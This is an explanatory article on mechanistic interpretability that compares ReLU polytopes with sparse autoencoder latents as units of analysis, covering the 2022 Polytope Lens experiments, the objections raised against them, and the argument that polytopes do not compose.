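# Polytopes and sparse dictionary latents as units for interpreting neural networks

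## Polytopes, directions and sparse dictionaries explained

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. A network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function. The list of numbers at one layer for one input position (such as a word fragment in a text or a patch of an image) is an activation vector, and the space of all such lists is activation space.

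Reading the billions of weights in a large network does little to explain why it gave a certain answer or to predict what it would do on an untested input, even though the weights are enough to reproduce everything it does. Researchers therefore split the network into parts that they can study one at a time, and the kind of part they choose is the unit of analysis. Only some ways of splitting yield parts that make sense on their own. It also matters whether the description is compositional, meaning that someone who understands the parts separately can combine them to describe new cases.

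*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposed the polytope as the unit for interpreting neural networks. A polytope is a region of activation space in which the network acts as a single affine map (one matrix multiplication plus one constant). Another proposed unit is the latent of a sparse autoencoder, a learned direction in activation space that is active on few inputs. Black and colleagues suggested that an account of neural networks might need both polytopes and a long list of directions, although the two proposals seem to be rivals.

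### Neurons, directions and superposition

The neuron is the obvious first candidate. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through the nonlinear function to produce one number. Some neurons have a clear role. In the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, researchers found neurons that detect curves. They understood these neurons well enough to replace them with handwritten versions with minimal loss of performance.

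Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Black and colleagues show one from a late layer of InceptionV1 that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. A neuron that responds to only one thing is called monosemantic.

A common explanation is that networks spread their features, the properties of the input that they represent, over several neurons. The natural unit is then a direction, which is a linear combination of neurons, or equivalently a vector in activation space. Suppose neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. Neither neuron alone identifies a car wheel, but the sum A + B is larger for a wheel than for any of the other four things by itself. A later neuron that subtracts a suitable threshold from A + B is on for wheels and off for each of the others.

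If a layer has at least as many neurons as features, each feature can have a direction at right angles to all the others. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles. For example, a layer of two neurons can represent three features with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A later neuron can read the first feature by taking the dot product of the layer's activations with (1, 0). The result is 1 when only the first feature is present, at strength 1, and −0.5 when only the second is present at that strength. The −0.5 is interference, which the neuron can remove by replacing negative numbers with zero. When all three features are present at equal strength, their vectors cancel and none of them can be read, so the arrangement suits features that seldom occur together. In 2022, Nelson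 Elhage and colleagues showed in toy models that networks do use superposition when features are sparse.

The example depends on the step that removes negative numbers. A description purely in terms of directions leaves that step out, and Black and colleagues wanted polytopes to fill this gap.

### How a ReLU layer cuts up its input space

The most common function for removing negative numbers is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, z) for an input z. Consider a layer of N such neurons between two weight matrices:

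$$y = W_{out}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{in}x + b)$$

Let $v_i$ be row i of $W_{in}$, $b_i$ the bias of neuron i, and $u_i$ column i of $W_{out}$. Neuron i computes $v_i \cdot x + b_i$, and is on where this is positive and off where it is negative. The points where it equals zero form a flat boundary, which is a line if x has two entries, a plane if it has three, and a hyperplane if it has more. The weights $v_i$ set the tilt of the boundary, and the bias shifts it.

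N neurons give N boundaries, which together cut the space into pieces called polytopes. Each polytope is an intersection of half-spaces, so it has flat sides and is convex (the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it). It may extend to infinity in some directions. No neuron switches on or off inside a polytope, so a list of which neurons are on identifies it. Written as a binary vector, with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off, this list is the activation pattern, which Black and colleagues call a spline code.

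The output on a polytope follows in two steps. Multiplying by $W_{out}$ means adding up its columns, each weighted by the output of its neuron:

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i \max(0,\; v_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

A neuron that is off contributes zero, and for a neuron that is on the maximum is just $v_i \cdot x + b_i$. So on the polytope,

$$y = \sum_{i\ \text{on}} u_i\,(v_i \cdot x + b_i) = \Big(\sum_{i\ \text{on}} u_i v_i^T\Big)x + \sum_{i\ \text{on}} b_i u_i$$

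Each $u_i v_i^T$ is a rank-one matrix, so it maps every input to a multiple of $u_i$. The matrix the layer applies on a polytope is the sum of these matrices for the neurons active there.

Two neurons are enough to see this. Let $v_1 = (1, 0)$ with $b_1 = -1$, and $v_2 = (0, 1)$ with $b_2 = 0$. Neuron 1 is on to the right of the vertical line $x_1 = 1$, and neuron 2 is on above the horizontal line $x_2 = 0$. Let $u_1 = (1, 1)$ and $u_2 = (1, -1)$. At x = (2, 3) neuron 1 computes 1 and neuron 2 computes 3, so both are on and y = 1·(1, 1) + 3·(1, −1) = (4, −2). At x = (0.5, 3) neuron 1 computes −0.5 and is off, and y = 3·(1, −1) = (3, −3). The four polytopes have these maps:

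| Neurons on | Region | Matrix: first row | Matrix: second row | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | $x_1 > 1$, $x_2 > 0$ | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| only neuron 1 | $x_1 > 1$, $x_2 < 0$ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| only neuron 2 | $x_1 < 1$, $x_2 > 0$ | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |
| neither | $x_1 < 1$, $x_2 < 0$ | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The matrix for "both" is the sum of the matrices for "only neuron 1" and "only neuron 2". In general, crossing the boundary of neuron i changes the matrix by $u_i v_i^T$ and the constant by $b_i u_i$. Black and colleagues therefore expect polytopes with similar activation patterns to apply similar maps, provided no neuron has unusually large weights. They measure how similar two patterns are by Hamming distance, the number of positions in which they differ. Switching one neuron changes the map a lot when there are only two neurons, but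 usually only a little when there are thousands.

The example also shows that an input's direction alone does not determine what the layer does. Scaling the input (2, 3) to a quarter of its length gives (0.5, 0.75), which has the same direction. Neuron 1 is now off because of its bias, so the output is (0.75, −0.75) rather than a quarter of the old output, (1, −0.5), and its direction has changed. Nair and Hinton (2010) pointed out in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines* that making an image uniformly brighter cannot switch a ReLU neuron whose bias is zero.

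### Deeper networks, and how many regions there are

Further layers add boundaries that bend in the original input space. Suppose a third neuron follows the example layer and is on where the first entry of y exceeds 2. Where both earlier neurons are on, that entry is $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, so the new boundary is the diagonal line $x_1 + x_2 = 3$. Where only neuron 2 is on, the entry is $x_2$ and the boundary is the horizontal line $x_2 = 2$. Where only neuron 1 is on, the boundary is the vertical line $x_1 = 3$. The three pieces join at (1, 2) and (3, 0), which lie on the first two neurons' boundaries. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) calls such boundaries "bent hyperplanes" and shows that they can bend only where they meet the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer.

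Each polytope is still convex, because the new boundary is flat inside any one region of the earlier layers. In *Deep Autoencoders*, Cosentino, Balestriero and colleagues (2020) write the matrix of the affine map on each polytope as a product of the weight matrices with a diagonal matrix between each pair. The diagonal entries are 1 for neurons that are on and 0 for neurons that are off. For three weight matrices, the product is $W_3 Q_2 W_2 Q_1 W_1$. Multiplying it out again gives a sum of rank-one matrices, but with one for each path through neurons that are on, instead of one for each neuron as in a single layer.

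A network's polytopes are the regions formed by its neurons' on/off boundaries, and they depend on which layers are counted. Black and colleagues take the activation space at some layer and draw the boundaries of all the neurons from there up to a chosen later layer, so including more later layers puts the same activation vector in a smaller polytope.

N neurons have $2^N$ conceivable activation patterns, but many of them occur nowhere. The three neurons above produce seven regions out of eight possible, because the third neuron is never on where both of the others are off. Three lines in general position in a plane also give seven. Hanin and Rolnick quote the general formula for one layer: N boundaries in general position in a space of n dimensions give

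$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{N}{k}$$

regions. This equals $2^N$ when N is no larger than n, and is close to $N^n/n!$ when N is much larger.

The largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and specially built weights achieve this growth. But Hanin and Rolnick prove that the average number, over random weights and biases that satisfy some mild conditions, has an upper bound that does not depend on depth. Roughly, a neuron creates many regions only if it crosses its threshold many times as the input moves, which takes either very steep functions or finely coordinated biases. Random weights give neither, and training does not seem to produce them. Hanin and Rolnick also trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels for points in a plane. The theory predicts about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, compared with $2^{96}$ ≈ 8 × 10²⁸ conceivable on/off patterns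 for 96 neurons. The trained networks had somewhat more regions when they memorised more points, but only by a small constant factor. The evidence for trained networks comes from small models, with the regions counted along lines or planes, so it is only suggestive for large ones.

A number of regions far below $2^N$ can still be very large. The reduction is large in the two-dimensional example because the input has only 2 dimensions and the layer has 96 neurons. GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, has layers of 3,072 neurons that read an activation vector of 768 numbers. If those neurons were ReLUs, the formula would allow roughly $2^{2490}$ regions out of $2^{3072}$ conceivable patterns. That is too many to list and explain one by one, so polytopes are useful as units only if they can be grouped or their maps can be built from shared pieces.

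The geometry is older than its use in interpretability. Black and colleagues trace it to Nair and Hinton, who observed that N units can divide the input space into $2^N$ regions, each with its own linear model. Razvan Pascanu and colleagues analysed the number of regions in more detail in 2014. *A Spline Theory of Deep Learning* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) connected a large class of deep networks to splines, which are functions pieced together from simple ones. It describes a layer as a max-affine spline operator, meaning that each output is the largest of several affine functions of the input. A ReLU neuron, for example, outputs the larger of two such functions, the constant zero and $v_i \cdot x + b_i$. The extended version, *Mad Max* (2018), also derives a distance between two images from the regions they fall in, an early use of regions to compare inputs.

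Many current networks use smooth functions such as GELU, a rounded version of ReLU, which blur the boundaries between polytopes. Balestriero and Baraniuk extended the theory to these functions by replacing the ones and zeros of the activation pattern with probabilities, so the map at a point is a weighted mixture of the maps of several regions. Attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different positions in the text, is harder to fit into the theory because it multiplies activation vectors together. Black and colleagues left it as an open problem.

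### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders start from superposition. If an activation vector is a sum of a few directions out of a long list, then perhaps one can learn the list from examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small model, separate from the network under study, trained to rebuild an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, set out the standard form. An encoder turns an activation vector x with n entries into a code z with d entries, where d may be much larger than n:

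$$z = \rho(W_{enc}x + b_{enc})$$

A decoder then rebuilds the vector from the code:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

Each of the d entries belongs to one latent. A latent has a row of $W_{enc}$, which determines when it is on, and a column of $W_{dec}$, its decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion to its value. Together the decoder vectors form the dictionary. The function ρ is the selection rule, which settles which latents are on. Three are in common use:

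- ReLU keeps a latent's value if it is positive and sets it to zero otherwise.
- JumpReLU keeps the value if it exceeds a threshold τ and sets it to zero otherwise.
- TopK keeps the K largest values and sets all the others to zero.

Training minimises a loss with two main terms. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between x and $\hat{x}$. The sparsity penalty, weighted by a constant λ, discourages the use of many latents at once. With ReLU, the penalty is commonly the sum of the absolute values in the code; with JumpReLU, it can be the number of nonzero entries. TopK needs no penalty because it fixes that number directly. L0 is the average number of latents active per input position. A low L0 leaves fewer latents to examine for each input but usually makes the reconstruction worse.

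For example, an SAE with three latents can use the three directions in the plane as both its encoder rows and its decoder vectors, with all biases set to zero. For the activation vector (2, 0), the latents compute 2, −1 and −1, ReLU leaves only the first, and the decoder returns 2·(1, 0), which matches the input exactly. When the first two features are both present at strength 1, the activation vector is (0.5, 0.87). The correct two latents are active, but at 0.5 each instead of 1, so the reconstruction has the right direction but half the length.

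Researchers train sparse dictionaries in the hope that the latents will be monosemantic where neurons are not. The person training the dictionary chooses its size, and a larger one can cause feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace one broad latent. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary model, closely related to the SAE, that is trained to predict a layer's output from its input. It models a step of the network's computation, whereas an SAE only reconstructs the vector it receives.

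An SAE with the ReLU rule has the same form as the layer in the two-neuron example, with latents in place of neurons, decoder vectors in place of the $u_i$, and one extra constant, so the rank-one formula applies to it unchanged. As Budd and colleagues note, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs are also affine on each region where the set of active latents stays fixed, although their output can jump at the boundaries. The on/off boundaries of an SAE's latents therefore cut activation space into polytopes, which we call the encoder's polytopes. They divide the same space as the network's polytopes, but the network's boundaries follow from the weights that produce its behaviour, while the encoder's come from a second model trained only to rebuild activation vectors with few latents.

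## The 2022 polytope lens experiments

Black and colleagues, who worked at the AI safety company Conjecture, posted their proposal on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, on 23 September 2022. They wanted to know whether a network's polytopes carry information about meaning or are only a mathematical fact about ReLU networks. They criticized directions for leaving out the nonlinear step, but did not want to discard them.

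Part of the complaint concerned interference, which thresholds remove for some combinations of features but not for others. Even with a complete list of a layer's feature directions, predicting what the next layer does with a mix of five features requires working out how much the five interfere at each neuron and which neurons end up above threshold. A different mix activates a different set of neurons, so Black and colleagues argued that a direction has a fixed effect only locally. They acknowledged that the problem would disappear if interference were negligible for the inputs that occur in practice.

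The rest of the complaint concerned scale. On the directions view, the direction of an activation vector encodes what the network represents, and the length encodes how strongly, so doubling the vector should not change the content. In a purely linear network, doubling a hidden activation vector doubles the score of every class, so the predicted class stays the same. Black and colleagues multiplied the activation vectors that images produce in a hidden layer of InceptionV1 by various factors, ran the later layers as usual, and found that the predicted class changed. When they scaled up the vector for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah.

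The new class was quite often related to the old one, as a cheetah is to other big cats, which suggests that direction carries much of the meaning. But a direction evidently keeps its meaning only over some range of lengths. The directions view does not specify that range, and Black and colleagues hoped that polytope boundaries would.

### Groups of nearby polytopes as units of meaning

A single polytope is far too small to be a useful unit in a large network, so the proposal depends on neighbouring polytopes having similar maps. In a single layer, as the first section showed, switching neuron i changes the matrix by $u_i v_i^T$. If two polytopes differ in a set D of neurons, their matrices differ by the sum of these terms, each with a plus or minus sign. Black and colleagues suggest measuring the difference by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. By the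 triangle inequality,

$$\Big\lVert \sum_{i \in D} \pm\, u_i v_i^T \Big\rVert_F \;\le\; \sum_{i \in D} \lVert u_i \rVert\, \lVert v_i \rVert$$

So two polytopes that differ in whether ten neurons are on have matrices that differ by at most ten such terms, while each matrix may be the sum of a thousand or more. In a deeper network, switching one neuron still changes the matrix by a rank-one term, but $u_i$ is then the neuron's effect on the final output through all the later neurons that are on, which can be large. The matrices are therefore similar only in expectation.

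A network can treat two inputs similarly by placing their activation vectors in nearby polytopes. Black and colleagues proposed that a feature is a group of nearby polytopes with similar maps, and compared single polytopes to atoms and the groups to molecules. They saw this as an amendment to the view that features are directions, since vectors in nearby polytopes usually point in similar directions.

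An explanation in terms of polytopes would trace what the 2022 paper calls representational flow. Two photographs of cats may lie far apart in the input space, and the layers have to bring them together. The layers also have to separate neighbouring activation vectors that may need different treatment. The affine maps of the groups of polytopes involved produce both kinds of movement.

They drew three testable predictions from the proposal:

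- A polysemantic direction should run through several regions that are each monosemantic.
- Boundaries should be denser between dissimilar features than between similar ones.
- When someone scales an activation vector, the predicted class should tend to change where the vector crosses many boundaries.

They judged that their experiments supported the first two predictions and supported the third only in part.

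### Clusters of activation vectors and of activation patterns

Black and colleagues looked for regions with a single meaning using HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups densely packed points. In InceptionV1, they clustered the activation vectors at one fixed position in the image. In GPT-2 small, they used texts from the Pile, a large public collection, and clustered the values of a layer's 3,072 neurons just before the nonlinear function. Sharkey later explained in the forum discussion that they sampled six evenly spaced positions out of 1,024 in each text, leaving out the first 100.

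*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* found that most of the clusters were monosemantic in both InceptionV1 and GPT-2 small. InceptionV1 had clusters for particular kinds of animal, and later layers of GPT-2 small had clusters for DNA sequences and specific emotional states.

Black and colleagues then clustered activation patterns instead, using Hamming distance, so the algorithm used only which neurons were above threshold. The clusters were again interpretable. One in an early layer contained "http" and "https", and one in a later layer contained terms for groups of patients in medical trials. Patterns taken over several of the last layers gave clusters for references to tables and figures in scientific papers, for decimal points and for spans of time. They found it mildly surprising that meaning survives without the size of any activation. Their explanation is that each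 entry of the pattern places the activation vector on one side of a boundary, and thousands of such constraints together confine it to a small region.

These clusters are weaker evidence for polytopes than they may look. In the forum discussion, a commenter separated two claims. One is that a network maps inputs with similar meanings to nearby activation vectors, which is unsurprising and, as Black and colleagues point out, is why nearest-neighbour search works. The other is that when a neuron responds to several unrelated things, those meanings occupy separate stretches of its direction. Testing this would involve projecting each activation vector onto the neuron's direction and clustering the resulting numbers. If each cluster had a clear meaning, that would be real evidence for the first prediction. Sharkey confirmed that the clustering used whole vectors, so it tested only the claim about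 nearby vectors.

Black and colleagues judged by inspection whether a cluster had one meaning, and did not report a score or a count of clusters that failed. They also did not repeat the clustering on an untrained network. Sharkey added that "monosemantic" meant one thing at one level of abstraction, and that this one thing could be a combination of features. For instance, a cluster of table references could combine scientific prose, an opening bracket and a number.

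The comparison with directions did not favour polytopes either. Black and colleagues applied non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to layer 4 of GPT-2 small to find 64 directions. NMF approximates a set of activation vectors by adding up a small number of shared directions. They then measured the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle) between each direction and every activation vector in their sample, and coloured the vectors by the cluster their activation patterns fell into. The NMF directions were largely monosemantic, although under a strong version of the proposal even these directions might cross many polytope boundaries and change meaning along the way. The same procedure found monosemantic directions in InceptionV1. Black and colleagues concluded that some directions keep their meaning across all the polytopes of a layer.

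Because cosine similarity ignores length, this test could not have settled the strong version, in which a direction means one thing at low magnitude and another at high magnitude. The plots also left out the vectors with small similarities. The experiment does show that a fairly simple method, without any reference to polytopes, finds directions with a clear meaning in a layer whose individual neurons look polysemantic.

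### Boundary density between image classes

There is good reason to expect boundaries between features. Suppose that inputs of class A sit at 0 on a line and inputs of class B sit at −2 and 2. No single threshold separates the classes, and no affine map can change that. Two ReLU neurons that compute max(0, x − 1) and max(0, −x − 1) can make the classes linearly separable. They map 0 to (0, 0), −2 to (0, 1) and 2 to (1, 0), and a straight line separates the first point from the other two. The neurons' boundaries are at 1 and −1, between the classes. Boundaries that remove interference should similarly fall between feature directions that are not at right angles.

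Black and colleagues first looked for this effect by eye. They took the plane through the activation vectors of three images in the 40,768-dimensional input space of a late layer of InceptionV1. They then computed the activation pattern at each point of a 4,096 by 4,096 grid on that plane. The boundaries were densest between the three images, but there were too many to compare classes this way.

The researchers measured the density of polytope boundaries directly. For each pair of images, they counted the neurons whose on/off state differed between the two activation vectors and divided by the Euclidean distance between the vectors. Dividing by distance matters because images of different classes produce activation vectors that lie further apart, so the line between them would cross more boundaries even at the same density. They then divided each result by the average over all pairs.

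In the trained network, density was lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes (Welch's t-test, t(1873.3) = −14.7, p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶). An untrained network had no such gap. The gap is hard to explain by chance, but Black and colleagues call it small, and it looks bigger than it is in their plot because the axis starts at 80%. Most of the boundaries between two images evidently have little to do with their classes.

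The gap widened in layers closer to the output, as the proposal implies. Two pictures of dogs may share few of the lines and curves that lower layers represent, but both have fur, a dog's face and a tail. A smaller share of the boundaries in lower layers is relevant to class.

The angle between activation vectors could confound this comparison. The scaling experiments below show that boundaries in the trained network are concentrated at lengths shorter than those of ordinary activation vectors, and the straight line between two vectors passes closer to the origin when the angle between them is wide. If images of different classes produce vectors at wider angles, the line between them crosses a region with more boundaries, which raises the density per unit of distance even if no boundary is related to class. The untrained network would not reveal this effect because its boundaries are not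 concentrated near the origin.

Black and colleagues also have some evidence less open to this worry. They moved from one image's activation vector to another's along an arc, which does not dip towards the origin, and estimated the local density at each step from 150 random points nearby. They report that the results, averaged over 200 such paths, were similar to those of the direct measurement. On the single path they plotted in detail, density was highest in the middle, where the predicted class changed most often, but they describe the trend as relatively weak.

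### Scaling towards and away from the origin

The third prediction returned to the cougar example. If polytope boundaries mark the range within which a direction keeps its meaning, the predicted class should change as the scaled vector passes through a region dense with boundaries. To test this, Black and colleagues scaled the activation vectors of images in layer 3a of InceptionV1 and plotted the class scores against the local boundary density.

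Boundary density peaked about halfway between the origin and the original vector in every direction tested, as if a shell of densely packed boundaries surrounded the origin. Scaling the vector up crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, but the class still changed many times, contrary to the prediction that class changes would occur where boundaries were dense.

The density has to fall because of the geometry. Let d be the direction of the vector and t its length. In a single layer, the vector crosses neuron i's boundary where $v_i \cdot (t d) + b_i = 0$, which is at $t = -b_i/(v_i \cdot d)$. It crosses each boundary at most once, so it crosses none beyond the largest of these values. The boundaries of deeper layers bend, and a ray can cross them several times, but the network has finitely many polytopes and each is convex, so the ray must still end in an unbounded polytope.

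The predicted class can also change without crossing a polytope boundary. Within one polytope, the class scores are an affine function of the activation vector, so each score is a constant plus a multiple of t. If one class scores 3 + 0.5t and another scores 1 + t, the first has the higher score when t is below 4 and the second when t is above 4, although no neuron has switched. Black and colleagues expected directions to be scale-invariant within a polytope, which is true only when the constant is negligible. In the two-neuron example of the first section, (2, 3) and (4, 6) lie in the same polytope and point in the same direction, but the layer maps them to (4, −2) and (9, −3), which point in different directions.

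Black and colleagues offered their own, looser explanation, that large activations can easily move a long way even under small transformations. They concluded that boundaries mark only the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning. This substantially weakens their position, because the scaling argument began with a class change caused by scaling up.

Even the inner limit is doubtful. The peak also appeared when Black and colleagues replaced the image's activation vector with Gaussian noise, so it is not specific to meaningful directions. It was absent from the untrained network, which suggests that training produces it, but that network is a poor control. Its activations converged on the same output whatever the input, so its predicted class never changed. Black and colleagues suspected a quirk of their version of InceptionV1, perhaps in its batch normalisation, but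 did not investigate.

### Objections from the forum discussion

A basic objection was that every ReLU network has polytopes, even one with random weights, so their existence is no reason to use them for interpretation. The commenter who raised this also thought that Black and colleagues had misdescribed the rival view, which is that directions have meanings after each nonlinear step and that the step turns one set of meaningful directions into another. The commenter argued that this view doesn't require the network to be linear, and that what needs explaining is how the nonlinear steps transform the directions.

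Sharkey held that polytopes become relevant only where a perfectly linear model fails, and that meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes can coexist. Both sides accept that the nonlinear step needs an explanation, and the remaining disagreement is whether groups of polytopes are a good way to explain it. The experiments offer a partial answer on the random network. The difference in density between classes appeared only after training, so the location of the boundaries reflects something the network learned.

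Another commenter thought the scaling experiment proved little. They argued that scaling a vector far beyond its usual length gives the later layers inputs unlike those they were trained on, so odd behaviour is to be expected. They also suggested measuring how much the output changes instead of counting the boundaries crossed. Sharkey agreed that there were many ways to see why the result is unsurprising. He said the experiment was aimed only at people who treat features as directions without saying at what magnitudes the directions are valid. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it leaves a smaller role for polytopes, since they failed to mark the upper end of the valid range.

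The objection most relevant to language models concerned layer normalisation. A transformer such as GPT-2 keeps a running activation vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the text, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Before each read, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. (It also applies a learned scale and offset, which one can fold into the weights that follow.) The vector (1, 2, 6) has mean 3 and standard deviation 2.16, so it becomes (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39). Doubling the vector to (2, 4, 12) gives the same result.

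So the layer reading a vector responds identically to a scaled copy of it, and scaling can never move the vector into another of that layer's polytopes. The commenter also concluded that layer normalisation should push networks, during training, towards storing features as directions, because the amount of rescaling depends on everything in the residual stream. A feature that relied on landing in a particular polytope could be lost whenever the other features grew or shrank, but a feature stored as a direction would survive.

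Sharkey thought this reasonable and said that he and his co-authors had not considered layer normalisation much. He pointed out that if every boundary passes through the origin, every polytope extends to infinity and polytopes are essentially directions. He added that each layer would still be nonlinear, and that the explanation would still have to account for that somewhere.

Layer normalisation stops scaling from moving an activation vector across a polytope boundary, but only when the whole vector is scaled and only within one layer. Strengthening one feature among several turns the vector towards that feature, which can still carry it across a boundary. If a layer adds f(x) to the residual stream x, it adds the same f(x) to 2x. Since 2x + f(x) generally points in a different direction from x + f(x), later layers receive different inputs even after normalisation.

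The objection limits what the cougar experiment can support. Black and colleagues ran their scaling tests on InceptionV1, which has no layer normalisation, so the tests give no direct evidence about GPT-2. Layer normalisation is easy to overlook because, as Conjecture pointed out in *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, its original purpose was to stabilise training. Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, used further training (fine-tuning) to remove it from every GPT-2 model with only a small loss of performance. GPT-2 models can evidently compute without the rescaling, but layer normalisation may still have influenced which representations they learned, because it was present throughout the original training.

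Black and colleagues were not sure whether the gains from using polytopes outweighed two drawbacks. The directions they used were valid only locally rather than everywhere, and they did not yet have a way to break their regions into features that one can understand independently. They wrote that polytopes would add relatively little if networks represent features mostly linearly.

### Stable regions in language models

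The proposal gives little indication of how large a group of polytopes with one meaning should be. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) later produced relevant evidence from transformers in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. For each pair of prompts, they recorded the two activation vectors, A and B, after the first layer at the last position of the text. They then replaced A with A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α between 0 and 1, ran the remaining layers, and measured how far the final activation vector moved.

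One pair of prompts shared the words "The house at the end of the street was" and ended with either "very" or "in". As the activation vector moved from one prompt's value to the other's in Qwen2-0.5B, a small open language model, the output hardly changed at first, then changed sharply, then hardly changed again. In another pair, a dusty book gave off a cloud of either "mist" or "dust", and the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the residual stream contains stable regions, within which small changes to the activation vector make little difference to the output, and that prompts with similar meanings tend to share a region.

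They repeated the measurement with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. In models with random weights, the curves were nearly straight. This is better evidence of learned structure than the 2022 clusters because it includes a clear comparison with untrained models and uses models that people actually train for language.

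These regions are also much larger than polytopes. Janiak and colleagues found that hundreds or thousands of gates (numbers that act like on/off switches for neurons) in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign between the two ends of a path that crossed only one jump. The count covers a single layer, so it is a loose lower bound on the number of polytope boundaries crossed.

The result fits the idea that meaning belongs to large groups of polytopes, but it does not confirm it, because Janiak and colleagues compared the gates only at the ends of each path. If most of the gates switched at the jump, dense boundaries would mark the edges of stable regions, as Black and colleagues predicted for semantic boundaries. If the gates switched evenly along the path, most polytope boundaries would be irrelevant to the output. Stable regions are also defined differently from polytopes. Small changes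 have little effect within a stable region, however many affine maps it contains, whereas a polytope's single affine map can be steep enough for small changes to have a large effect.

Janiak and colleagues describe their evidence on size as indirect. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, and the difference between similar and dissimilar prompts was smaller in the larger Qwen2 models. They suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions, so even prompts as similar as "mist" and "dust" may call for different outputs.

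## The objection that polytopes do not combine

Even if large groups of polytopes have clear meanings, they may still be poor units of analysis, because it is unclear how to combine them. A commenter in the 2022 forum discussion gave the example of wanting to find what photographs taken on sunny days have in common and add it to a photograph of a duck, to get a duck on a sunny day. This is roughly vector addition if features are directions. But if features are groups of polytopes, the sunny duck may belong to one group, a duck under a grey sky to another and a sunny beach to a third, and a list of these groups does not show that the sunny duck and the beach have anything in common.

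Written out in steps, the objection is:

1. A useful explanation reuses its parts, so that someone who has understood a part can recognise it in new inputs.
2. A polytope identifies the whole state of the network at once. It settles whether every neuron is on, and an activation vector in its interior lies in no other polytope.
3. Knowing that two activation vectors lie in two different polytopes does not tell anyone what they share.
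4. Therefore a list of polytopes, however complete, is not compositional.

The demand for reusable parts comes from the limits of human memory. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability from the AI company Anthropic, argued that decomposability lets people reason about a model without fitting all of it in their heads. They added that a decomposition is no help unless one can find the parts. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, gave the requirement a more exact form, which they call independent additivity. If e(z) is the explanation of a set of feature activations z, then

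$$e\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big) \approx \sum_i e(z_i)$$

The explanation of the sunny duck should consist of the explanation of the duck and the explanation of the sunshine, with nothing added to explain their combination.

Suppose a photograph can have or lack each of 20 independent properties. Twenty directions can represent every combination, but a list of separate cells needs an entry for each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. If there are 100 features and every input has exactly five of them, 100 directions can represent all the combinations, which would otherwise need 75,287,520 cells.

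The list is also much harder to learn. If each of the 20 properties is present in half of all photographs, ten million photographs provide about five million examples of each property but fewer than ten of each combination, on average. A combination missing from the sample gets no explanation, although the directions already cover it. Many combinations would not appear in real data, which shortens the list, but every new combination would still need a new entry.

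### Clustering as sparse coding with one active element

Black and colleagues had already conceded most of this objection in their original paper, where they called polytopes a more complete description than directions but not yet a decomposable one.

They also explained why their clusters could not supply one. Sparse coding approximates an activation vector as a sum of at most k directions from a long list. Clustering assigns the vector to one group, which amounts to approximating it by one entry from a list of group centres. So finding N clusters is like finding N directions of which only one can be active at a time, or sparse coding with k = 1. (The match is a little loose, since k = 1 sparse coding can also scale its one direction up or down.)

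Suppose the three directions at 120 degrees from the first section are features, and one or two of them are present at a time, always at strength 1. Sparse coding with k = 2 needs only the three directions. Clustering also needs an entry for each pair, at (0.5, 0.87), (0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0), and its list does not record that the entry at (0.5, 0.87) is related to the one at (1, 0).

Some methods fall between polytopes and sparse dictionaries. *Codebook Features* (2023) describes one that learns more elements than the layer has neurons and activates a small fraction of them at once, as sparse dictionaries do, but its elements are discrete codes. More than one code can be active, which is what matters for the objection.

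Ayonrinde and colleagues tested what happens as the number of active elements falls towards one. They trained SAEs of different widths on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and compared those with equal reconstruction error. In the widest and sparsest SAEs, the latents looked like whole digits copied from the dataset. In narrow SAEs with many active latents, they looked like small fragments. Between these extremes, they looked like pen strokes that could be part of several digits.

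They picked out the stroke dictionary by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the code for an input. With D latents, of which L0 are on, and B bits for each value, the length is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

because each active latent needs B bits for its value and log₂ D bits to say which latent it is. For an SAE on GPT-2 small with 25,000 latents, 65 of them on and 7 bits per value, this is 1,405 bits per token (a word fragment). Sending the 768 numbers of the activation vector directly, at the same precision, takes 5,376 bits.

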